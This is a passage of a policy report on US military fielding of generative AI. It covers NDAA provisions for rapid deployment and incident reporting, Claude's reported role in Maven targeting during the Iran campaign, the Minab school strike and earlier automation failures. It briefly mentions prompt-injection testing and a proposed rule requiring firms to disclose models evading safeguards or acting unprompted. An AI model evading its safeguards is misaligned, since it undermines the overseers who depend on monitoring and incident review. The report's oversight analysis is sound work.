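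The method works well for common errors. Suppose 5 percent of hand-written plans contain a serious error and 8 percent of plans made with the assistant do. Graders would need about 1,060 plans from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Ten headquarters that each write 40 plans a week would produce enough for one group in less than three weeks, although a real trial would take longer because plans from the same staff tend to resemble one another. For failures that occur in one plan in 10,000, the comparison would need far more plans than anyone could grade.

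Grading is the main burden of running a pilot. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a one-week field experiment in a public body, in which two subject experts scored every answer in a document task, a job that took each of them several hours. The tools also went down for up to three hours at a time, and the researchers don't know how this affected the results. An army would face the same problems on a larger scale, but a few weeks of graders' time is a small expense compared with a department-wide rollout.

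A staged rollout lets an army compare units that have the tool with units that don't, but only until every unit has it. To find out whether planners are losing their skills, an army would have to make a few brigades wait much longer than the rest. GenAI.mil opened to everyone on the same day, so the Pentagon gave up the simplest chance to measure its effect.

### Section 1512 of the 2027 defence bill

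The House has considered a formal process for releasing new models, though the process is meant mainly to speed up deployment. Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft would have the CDAO create an Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework. The goal is to put AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms, such as GenAI.mil, within 30 days of their public release.

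A model would have to pass a security review and a technical assessment and receive authorisation. Officials would reuse earlier approval documents where they could. Security testing would include deliberate attacks on the model and checks on its supply chain. A registry would then track each system's versions, performance, security and compliance.

These are real checks, but most of them concern security. The section sets no minimum accuracy, doesn't require release to a small group first, and doesn't specify what results would lead to a model being withdrawn. The only metrics it requires are how long officials take to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a system. Reporting these times to Congress every year gives the office a stronger incentive to move quickly than to stop.

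The section requires the framework to comply with all applicable test and evaluation requirements. That requirement may be weaker than it seems, because the Pentagon's manual on realistic AI testing, as issued, doesn't apply to generative AI.

The 30-day goal is defensible because new models are often better than the ones they replace, and a slow process leaves staff with the older model's mistakes. The text also allows staging, though it doesn't require it. The CDAO could give a model to 1 percent of users on day ten and use the registry to decide whether to continue.

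Section 1513 of the same draft comes closer to staged release. It would require safeguards for systems with conditional or temporary approval, and twice-yearly reports on which systems officials had approved, restricted or suspended. But it covers only systems that influence the use of force, so it would not apply to an ordinary office chatbot.

The House committee kept section 1512 in the bill it approved in June, according to JED. Like section 1513, it was not law on 8 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee released a compromise text that day, but it is unclear whether that text includes section 1512.

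### The case against going slowly

Some strategists think that review gates do more harm than good. Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that Western defence programmes, which typically take five to ten years, can't keep up with enemies who improve their weapons in combat. The main example is Russia's Lancet attack drone, whose makers respond within weeks when operators report a problem.

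This is a strong argument against five-year programmes, but a much weaker one against a rollout that takes a few months. The Lancet example also depends on quick, clear feedback. Operators can often see whether a drone hit its target, and Russia claims a hit rate of 77.7 percent. A staff officer gets no such feedback when a summary leaves out a clinic. To improve a planning assistant as quickly as Russia improves its drones, an army would first need a way to count the assistant's errors.

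A more practical objection is that people who have to wait for an approved chatbot will use an unapproved one and paste sensitive material into it. This worry was one reason for NIPRGPT, and it led Task Force Lima to recommend expanding the military's own chatbots. Kreps gives a parallel from Ukraine, where soldiers coordinated through WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient. Ukraine's government banned Telegram on state-issued devices in September 2024, warning that Russia could use it to track movements and aim missiles.

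Some evidence suggests that the same thing happened with chatbots. Several DefenseScoop sources said personnel had already been using commercial models for award packages, emails and performance reviews. Emilia Probasco, a former Pentagon official, told Fox News that parts of the workforce were "probably" using AI on their home computers, so GenAI.mil was likely to improve security. But nobody seems to have published how many people did this or how much sensitive data they exposed.

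The objection is a good reason to release a secure chatbot early for low-risk work, but not to open it for every use on the first day. An army could give everyone a tool for emails and summaries while a few units test it for planning and intelligence work. Kreps recommends approved alternatives for common tasks and clear guidance on data, and wants units to report unapproved use where it continues. An approved chatbot makes the same kinds of mistakes as a public one, so moving people onto it reduces leaks much more than errors.

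A stepped release, in which some units get the approved tool before others, would show how much the tool reduces the use of public chatbots. If visits to public chatbots from military networks fell in the units that had the tool and stayed level in those still waiting, that would be clear evidence that delay carries a security risk. Network records would miss people using their own phones, so the army would also need an anonymous survey.

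## Reports of generative AI in wartime targeting

Some militaries use tools in war before testing is finished, and reports from the war then become part of the evidence. The main case for generative AI is Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, which included Claude at the time, despite the Pentagon's ongoing dispute with Anthropic. Journalists also reported that the military used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but gave few details.

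Most of what is public about AI in the Iran campaign comes from brief official statements and from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### Who gave the numbers

Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used Claude through Maven "to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets" in the first 24 hours. This claim seems to merge two separate reports.

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The Sentinel, he called the campaign "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning". In a Washington Post passage reproduced on the website skybrian-links, two unnamed people said that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. No official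 seems to have said how many of the suggested targets were among the more than 1,000 struck.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gave a total of about 6,000 targets for the first 13 days, and a later edition gave more than 11,000 for the first 29. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the White House announced on 8 April that forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Some articles report this figure as 13,000 "strikes", but several missiles can hit one target.

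| Days since the start | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 13 | About 6,000 | About 420 |
| 29 | More than 11,000 | About 310 |
| 38 | More than 13,000 | About 220 |

The pace fell by more than three-quarters. The supply of targets worth hitting probably affected it more than software did, since a pace set by software should have held steady or risen as staff got used to the tools. By 11 March, President Trump was saying there was "practically nothing left to target", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).

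It is also unclear how much faster the campaign was than earlier ones. CSIS describes the pace of the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither comparison separates the effect of AI from that of having more aircraft, missiles or time to prepare.

### One target every 86 seconds

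Striking 1,000 targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That figure measures how often forces struck a target, not how long anyone spent considering it.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said the US has compiled its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades, with scrutiny by military lawyers. Reviewers normally check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

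Many people can also review targets at the same time. The average time for each target is:

number of reviewers × hours each one works ÷ number of targets

Central Command has not published the number of reviewers, so the actual time per target could be much higher or lower than 86 seconds. If each reviewer worked 12 hours, 1,000 targets would get an average of 72 minutes each with 100 reviewers, or about seven minutes with ten. An average would also not show whether some targets were never rechecked.

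A Bloomberg investigation in September 2026 provides better evidence of haste. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises it at length. Bloomberg found that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left staff far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Using Maven, they built and vetted target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. This is compatible with Albergotti's account, since a list compiled over decades can still get a rushed final check, and its old entries are the most likely to be out of date.

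### What Claude did and what it did not do

Targeting has several steps, all of which people did before language models existed. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes them, following the journalist Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets to weapons, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners and operations staff turn the result into orders for air crews.

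The table combines that sequence with what officials and reporters have said about the software.

| Step | Older software | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | Computer vision labels possible targets | No reported role | Analysts check the labels |
| Building the target list | Maven compares databases and other sources | Accounts conflict | Intelligence staff keep the lists of targets and protected sites |
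| Choosing a weapon | An algorithm ranks the options | Unclear | A specialist picks the weapon and a lawyer advises |
| Approving the strike | None | No reported role | A commander decides |
| Judging the damage | Maven brings the imagery together | Helped to evaluate strikes, by one account | Staff watch the effects |

The most important disagreement among the reports is over the target list. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". That fits the Washington Post's account of suggested targets, but the New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated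 interface, and Albergotti describes it as a tool for scanning and summarising documents.

These accounts may describe the same thing. Suppose an officer asks for every radar site near the coast, ranked by importance. Claude turns the request into a database query, and the screen shows a ranked list with coordinates. One witness might say that Claude suggested the targets, and another that the database did.

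What could go wrong depends on how the coordinates reach the screen. If they go straight from the database, Claude can't alter them, though it may misread the request and leave out a site. If they pass through the model's own text, it could also change a digit. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon seems to have said publicly which happens, and Anthropic may not know. Its chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets, according to Amnesty International USA.

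Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools were sifting vast amounts of data in seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He didn't name any system. His statement is good evidence that AI was in use and that a person at least formally approved each strike, but it doesn't show how closely that person reviewed the strike before approving it.

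### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm in war, has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. At least 95 others were injured. Early reports put the death toll as high as 175. In April the local prosecutor reduced the Iranian count from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers.

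Weapons experts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. Of the countries fighting, only the United States is known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the US responsible. The government has not formally accepted this finding, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. Cooper told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike".

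The findings of an independent investigation reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, but officials then wanted further review. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In September, a Pentagon spokesperson said the matter was still under investigation. The causes are therefore known only from leaks, satellite images and reporters' work.

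#### How the school became a target

The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base. Satellite images show that the watchtowers disappeared, new public entrances opened, and a sports field and brightly painted walls appeared. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies much of the military's targeting data, still labelled the building a military target. Officers at Central Command used that data to create the coordinates for the strike.

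There were several chances to catch the mistake. Bloomberg reported that one analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main military database. A letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth from Senator Kaine's office (2026), sent almost five months after the strike, cites public reports of that analyst's concerns. Intelligence officers are supposed to check the agency's old data against recent imagery. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to do so, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

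Most of the people whose job was to look for such mistakes were gone. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Hegseth had drastically cut the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. Bloomberg's sources said that Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site in Minab before the strike.

#### Whether AI played a part

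There is fairly good evidence that an old database entry put the school on the target list, and no public evidence that a language model did. Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had looked at whether AI models were to blame, and that human error was the more likely cause. Albergotti's sources agreed. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize how the Pentagon tests AI, also concluded in August that the evidence did not point to a discrete AI error.

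The September reporting makes a different claim. Officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Some staff at Central Command had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. The newsletter's headline that the Pentagon blames AI goes well beyond these accounts.

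If the report is right, the staff made an error of omission, the form of automation bias that the West Point experiment did not test. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The staff may therefore have been relying on a check that Maven did not yet perform.

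It is also unclear which part of Maven they were relying on. The reports blame "AI" or "Maven" but do not say whether anyone consulted Claude about the Minab site, or whether Claude ranked the compound or summarised its file, so blaming over-reliance on generative AI would be a guess.

A benchmark or a red-team exercise on Claude would probably not have exposed this weakness, because the harm could occur without the model making a mistake. Testers could have exposed it in a field exercise by adding a few outdated records to a practice target list and checking whether the staff or the software caught them.

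#### Similar mistakes before language models

In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) lists two later American errors in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

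These cases support her view that the institution deserves most of the blame. They don't rule out that AI contributed, since software that lets a staff process more targets also lets it process more bad records. If one record in a thousand is wrong and nobody rechecks them, a list of 100 targets will probably contain no mistakes, but a list of 13,000 will contain about 13.

### Claims that the tools reduce error

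Supporters of these tools claim that they save work without lowering quality. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because the screen makes it easy for people to check the software's labels. It cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. The exercises are impressive evidence of efficiency, but they don't show that the 20 soldiers made as few mistakes as the larger cell about who was in a building.

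The other claim is that AI could have prevented the Minab strike. Albergotti points out that software can compare old and new satellite images in detail, and that even an internet search would have found the school. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. The Decoder reports that targeting experts similarly suggest automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing anything odd.

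This is a good idea, and an army could test it on old lists with little effort. Suppose that 10 of 13,000 targets have become schools or clinics since they were last checked. If the software flags nine of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it will raise about 660 alarms. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 110 hours, less than a day's work for 20 people. The tenth site would remain on the list, and the staff might trust the list more after the check, so they would need to know how often the check fails.

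The official record of the war does not show whether the tools reduced harm. The White House said all 13,000 targets were legitimate. Cooper said his staff had examined 39 reported incidents of harm to civilian sites and only the one in Minab correlated with an American strike. His staff checked incidents that journalists had already listed and did not examine the rest of the targets, so his finding does not amount to one error in 13,000.

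### Maven's accuracy and the case of Lavender

The most often quoted accuracy figure for Maven measures image recognition. In tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 percent, according to Air Force Times.

Those results are at least two years old and do not measure Claude's performance. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since then but gives no new score, and no newer public test seems to exist. The 60 percent figure also can't be read as the share of strikes that hit the right target, because analysts check the labels and many targets do not depend on them. Better object recognition might not have saved the school, because the mistake was about what the building was used for.

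Outside the United States, the most widely cited case is Lavender, an Israeli system that was not generative AI. *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported in April 2024 that Lavender used patterns in data about people in Gaza to score how likely they were to be militants. According to the magazine, the system flagged some 37,000 people, officers estimated that about 10 percent of these identifications were wrong, and reviewers spent around 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack.

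The Israeli military denied this, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently. The magazine relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, and outsiders have not been able to inspect the system.

If the officers' estimate is right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The 20-second figure would also be much stronger evidence of hasty review than the 86-second figure from Iran, because it comes from people describing how long they took. Lavender is relevant to generative AI only because both can give reviewers more recommendations than they have time to examine. Its error rate can't be applied to a language model, which works differently and makes different mistakes.

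### What reports from a war can prove

A well-sourced case report can establish that a military used generative AI. Consistent accounts from officials, court records and several news organisations now make it hard to doubt that US forces had a language model in their main targeting system during a major war. Repeated coverage of Claude's role adds less evidence than it appears to, because many articles, such as The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), retell the same Washington Post story, which relies on a few unnamed sources.

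A case can also show that a failure is possible and how it happens, especially when investigators publish their findings. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a Pentagon advisory board later found that the operators had no way to question the system when its assumptions no longer held, a finding specific enough for a designer to act on. The Minab inquiry could be as useful if the Pentagon released it, particularly if it records what Maven showed the staff. Kreps warned in 2025 that without reliable logs, investigators can't trace which inputs shaped a recommendation.

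Such cases can't establish a failure rate, however many are reported. Reporters investigated Minab because more than 150 people died there, most of them children. If a similarly outdated record had led to a strike on an empty warehouse, probably nobody outside the military would have heard of it. Successful checks don't make the news either, such as when an analyst removes a school from the target list in time. To estimate the rate, someone would have to examine a random sample of all 13,000 targets.

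A case report also cannot show what would have happened without the tool. The Minab compound was already in the target database, so the US might have struck the school without AI, as it struck the embassy in Belgrade. But in a slower campaign, someone might have had time to find the analyst's note from 2019.

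## Incident reporting and review after fielding

Post-deployment review combines monitoring, incident reports, audits and investigations of systems in service. Journalists mostly hear about failures that kill people, but an army that reviews its own systems can also learn from failures that hurt nobody, provided that someone records them.

Suppose a captain asks the brigade's planning assistant to summarise a 40-page report on the roads to the river. Page 31 warns that retreating troops may have mined the eastern road. The summary leaves the warning out, and the staff plan to send the next day's fuel convoy that way. In the evening a sergeant who happens to have read the whole report asks why. The staff change the route and nobody gets hurt.

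### What a review needs

The captain first has to recognise this as an incident. If the army's definition covers only accidents, a bad summary does not count. He also has to feel safe reporting it. If he expects a reprimand for not reading the report himself, he will probably fix the route without reporting the error.

Investigators then need logs of the captain's request, the passages the software passed to the model, the model's version and settings, and the full answer. Several faults would have looked the same to the captain. The search step may have picked ten passages and skipped page 31, or page 31 may have been a scanned image that the software couldn't read. The model may also have received the warning and left it out of the summary. Investigators can rerun the request 100 times with the text of page 31 included. If the warning appears in every summary, the fault probably lies in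 the search or the scan, and a better model would not fix it.

Someone must also have the power to restrict the tool during the investigation. A mild restriction would be enough here, such as an order to read route reports in full. An investigator who can only recommend this has to persuade officers who rely on the summaries every day.

Incident reports will miss most omissions from AI-generated summaries, because the soldiers who use a summary usually have not read the original document. Reviewers can look for the rest by comparing 200 summaries a month, chosen at random from the logs, with their source documents. If four of the 200 have a serious omission, the true rate is probably between 1 and 5 percent.

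### Why an updated model needs retesting

Monitoring is slow to detect that an update has made a system worse. Suppose an update doubles the rate of serious omissions from 2 to 4 percent. Reviewers would need to check about 1,140 summaries from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 50 summaries a week, checking the new version alone would take 23 weeks. Kane and Chaudhry write that frontier models update every few months, so the supplier might replace the new version before anyone knew it was worse.

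Before the update reaches the staff, a retest could show whether the new version omits warnings. The army would keep a set of old reports in which experts have marked every warning, run them through the new version overnight, and count the warnings it omits. It should repeat the test after a change to the search tool or the standing instructions, since either can cause an omission.

Retesting can't replace monitoring, because it covers only the kinds of document in the test set. If the brigade moves to a country where road reports arrive as photographs of handwritten notes, the assistant may perform much worse even though it hasn't been updated. Monitoring could reveal this, and the reviewers could then add some of the notes to the test set.

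Kane and Chaudhry want testers to repeat tests for hallucination and prompt injection on every new version. They would allow faster, provisional security approval followed by continuous monitoring, but would keep a separate check of whether the model does its job.

### Section 1501 of the House defence bill

The most detailed American proposal for such a system is section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft, which Brown calls the first of its kind in *New AI incident reporting program proposed for DoD*. It would require the Pentagon to set up one department-wide programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Unlike section 1513, section 1501 would also cover office chatbots.

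An event would count as an incident if it met any of four descriptions.

| What the AI system does | Whether the captain's summary counts |
|---|---|
| Causes unintended operational, safety or security harm | No, because the sergeant caught the omission |
| Operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits | Only if someone had approved a relevant rule, such as "keep every safety warning" |
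| Materially degrades performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions | Doubtful for a single summary |
| Behaves in a way that could foreseeably have led to significant unintended harm | Yes, because the convoy could have hit a mine |

The summary clearly qualifies only under the last description, which covers near misses. Without that description, the programme might not learn of the fault until a convoy hit a mine.

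All four descriptions concern what the AI system does, so they may leave out some cases of over-reliance. If staff trust software to make a check it was never built to make, as some reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab, the software may still have worked as designed. The draft's separate definition of a vulnerability includes a "systemic issue" in a system or related component, and an official might read that broadly enough to cover such cases.

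The captain would have to report promptly, but the draft sets no deadline. It protects service members, civilian employees and contractors who report in good faith from retaliation "on the basis of that report alone", so the captain's colonel could still reprimand him for not reading page 31. The draft also calls for emphasizing non-punitive reporting, so the Pentagon could write stronger protection into its own rules.

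A designated official would then decide whether the incident needs a local, program-level or department-wide response. If the captain had asked only about road surfaces, training his staff might be enough. A fault in the planning assistant's search step would need a response from the program that runs it. If GenAI.mil used the same search software, the whole department would need to respond. The official can't tell these cases apart without logs. The draft requires a way to share logs but does not say that every system must keep them.

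The choice of level matters because the strictest duty applies only to department-wide cases. In those cases, the official must require a written plan of correction and confirm that any repairs in it were made before use continues. In a program-level case, the official coordinates whatever response seems appropriate, such as retesting or limits on use. The draft requires no particular response to a local case. A targeting tool with a dangerous fault could therefore stay in use without a confirmed repair if the official rated the fault as program-level. The official would face pressure to choose that rating, since a department-wide one might halt a tool that a million people use.

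Even in a department-wide case, the official would only have to confirm that the repairs were made, not that they worked. Here, testers could check whether the repairs worked by running the road report through the assistant again.

Under the draft, the Pentagon would report to Congress every year from 2027 to 2031 on the number of incidents, their levels, the trends and the corrections. The reports would be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed. The draft doesn't require the Pentagon to report how often people used each system, so Congress could not calculate an incident rate. If reported incidents rose from 50 to 500 in a year, the software might have got worse, or staff might have become more willing to report.

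#### Status in December 2026

MeriTalk listed the reporting programme among the provisions of the bill that the House committee approved in June. The House and Senate released differing versions of the final bill on 8 December, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). It is unclear whether either version includes the programme, which was not law on that date. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot of automated tools for managing data security in AI systems, but that would help little with a missing warning.

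A separate Senate bill, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would require reports from companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the requirements. Companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem is material. They would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted.

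The two proposals would complement each other. A supplier may learn from civilian customers about a fault that no soldier has noticed. But if the captain was working on a classified network, the supplier would not hear about his summary unless the military passed it on.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The review of the two Patriot shootdowns is a useful precedent because investigators published what they found. Patriot's radar and software track and classify aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew thought the missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April,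 Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

A British board of inquiry reported in May 2004 that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also found that the battery was working without its full communications equipment, which gave it a poorer picture of the sky. If the board was right, narrower criteria might have saved the aircraft even with the other faults.

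The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in a study summary published in January 2005 that Patriot had done well against missiles but had trouble identifying friendly aircraft and sharing information with other systems. The batteries also ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

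Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. A test with 1,000 friendly flights would have had only about a 5 percent chance of producing one. These figures are rough, since many of the flights never came near a Patriot. The review could therefore find something that prewar testing might easily have missed.

But the reviews were slow. The second shootdown came ten days after the first, the British findings after 14 months, and the board's summary after 22 months. No full investigation could have finished in ten days, so someone must have the power to restrict a system while the evidence is incomplete.

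The fixes took even longer. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which meant changing the software, the displays and the training. Fourteen years after the shootdowns, John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the problem, was still arguing in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews needed much deeper training to supervise such an automated system.

Updates to a language model could also hinder an investigation. If a supplier updates its model every three months, it will have done so about seven times within 22 months of a mistake. Investigators may then be unable to rerun the request that went wrong, unless the contract requires someone to keep a working copy of each version.

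### Near misses in aviation

Civil aviation has learned a lot from near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. The crew reported it and United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

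The US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA confidential reports, and NASA removes the names before adding any report to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, pays for the system but does not run it. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

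Section 1501 follows this model only in part. It protects the act of reporting, whereas the aviation system also offers relief from punishment for the mistake itself. Section 1501 also lets the defence secretary choose any "appropriate official" to receive reports, including one responsible for AI adoption. An official with no stake in the rollout would be better, for the same reason that pilots trust NASA more than the agency that can suspend them.

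Near misses are harder to notice in military staff work than in aviation. A pilot who almost hits a mountain usually finds out, but a staff whose convoy happens to miss the mines may never learn that they were there. Confidential reports alone would therefore work less well for a planning assistant than for an airliner, and reviewers would have to rely more on random checks of the logs.

Secrecy makes it harder to share warnings. A brigade on one classified network may have no access to reports on another, whereas an airline in Texas can read about an error in Ohio. The supplier's engineers may lack the clearance to see the logs. Removing names isn't enough to make a military report safe to share, because the place and date may reveal an operation, but an investigator may need those details.

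Some of this loss is avoidable. A notice that says "The search tool skips scanned pages" would reveal nothing about the river crossing, and it would let every other staff with the same tool protect itself. The official who receives the full report could write such a notice within a day and send it to every unit. Section 1501 allows this because it includes alerts and the sharing of lessons.

### Reviews of generative AI so far

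By June 2026 the Pentagon had not disclosed an error rate for GenAI.mil, and it is unclear whether it has since. A single average would not be very useful. Supply clerks and intelligence analysts need separate figures, because a clerk may want an email drafted while an analyst may want a summary of a thousand pages.

Two independent bodies could measure how often military AI systems are right. The Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Pentagon's inspector general audits the department from within. Both reviewed military AI before generative tools became widespread, but they examined its administration rather than its accuracy. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed the management of Project Maven's contracts, and in 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon lacked department-wide guidance for buying AI. It is unclear whether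 either body has since audited GenAI.mil or the language models in Maven.

The 2026 defence act requires a broader check. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's *The NDAA* (2026), a team drawn from across the defence department must write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The law lets the department set the performance standards. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users than that. The department could therefore have to assess an email assistant but not a targeting tool used by 40 officers. The team was due to be set up by 1 June 2026, but Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had not done so.

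The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff review the most serious outcomes. Under a policy from December 2023, commands assess reports of civilian casualties, including those from outside groups, and decide whether American operations more likely than not caused them. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress wrote into law in 2022, is supposed to spread the lessons. These offices could connect a death to a faulty AI summary only if they have the software's logs and someone who can interpret them.

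After the cuts at the centre and at Central Command, far fewer people are available to do that. It is unclear whether either had regained staff by December 2026. Myers (2026) reported on 9 December, in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*, that the latest defence bill would add oversight of the Iran war. More congressional oversight would be welcome, but it can't replace investigators inside the commands who have access to the targeting files.

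### The burden on units and the risk of exposure

Reporting takes time that units may not have, and reviewing the reports takes staff. If staff use generative AI a million times a day and report one use in 1,000, they file 1,000 reports a day. At 15 minutes each, sorting those reports would take about 31 full-time analysts, before any investigation begins. A department of about three million people could staff this, but a small office would soon have a backlog, and people stop reporting when they never hear back.

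Reporting can be much less work for the captain, who could press a button next to the answer to save the log, write one sentence about the problem, and answer questions after the operation. Software could group similar reports so that 300 complaints about badly worded emails do not delay a report about a minefield. It would be reasonable to ask for full reports only where an error could hurt someone or mislead a commander.

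A more serious worry is that enemies could exploit incident reports. A central database of every prompt that makes a military model fail would be a valuable target for spies, and publishing an unfixed weakness could help an attacker. Section 1501 requires procedures to protect sensitive and classified reports, which lowers the risk but does not remove it. The most dangerous details, such as a working prompt injection, should probably go only to the people fixing the fault.

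This is a good argument against publishing everything, but not against collecting reports. An enemy can study the public versions of many of these models and may find the same weaknesses without a leak. Secrecy within the military would then mainly keep its own units from learning about them. Much of what the public needs is harmless to release. An adversary would learn very little from an error rate for summaries of personnel files, for example. The Pentagon's operational test office has published yearly accounts of faults in American weapons for decades.

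## How the speed of fielding compares with the speed of study

A test result is most useful while the model it describes is still in service. The Pentagon may keep a model in service for only a few months, but some of the studies Congress and the president have ordered will take years.

### How many people use GenAI.mil

The most quoted growth figure comes from Under Secretary Emil Michael. In June 2026 he said the department had 80,000 AI users in December and now had 1.5 million people using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. Other officials have since given figures that conflict with his.

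| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before GenAI.mil | 80,000 | People in the department using generative AI |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | Daily users, by Michael's account |
| Early July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Users, apparently in total |
| 31 August 2026 | More than 1.7 million | Everyone who had used the platform since its launch |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million | Everyone who had used the platform |
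| 22 September 2026 | About 500,000 | People using generative AI nearly every day |
| Late September 2026 | More than 2 million | Users in a single week |

The July figure comes from *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026), and the August figure comes from the Pentagon's announcement, as MeriTalk reported it. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) attributes both figures for 22 September to Michael's deputy, James Mazol.

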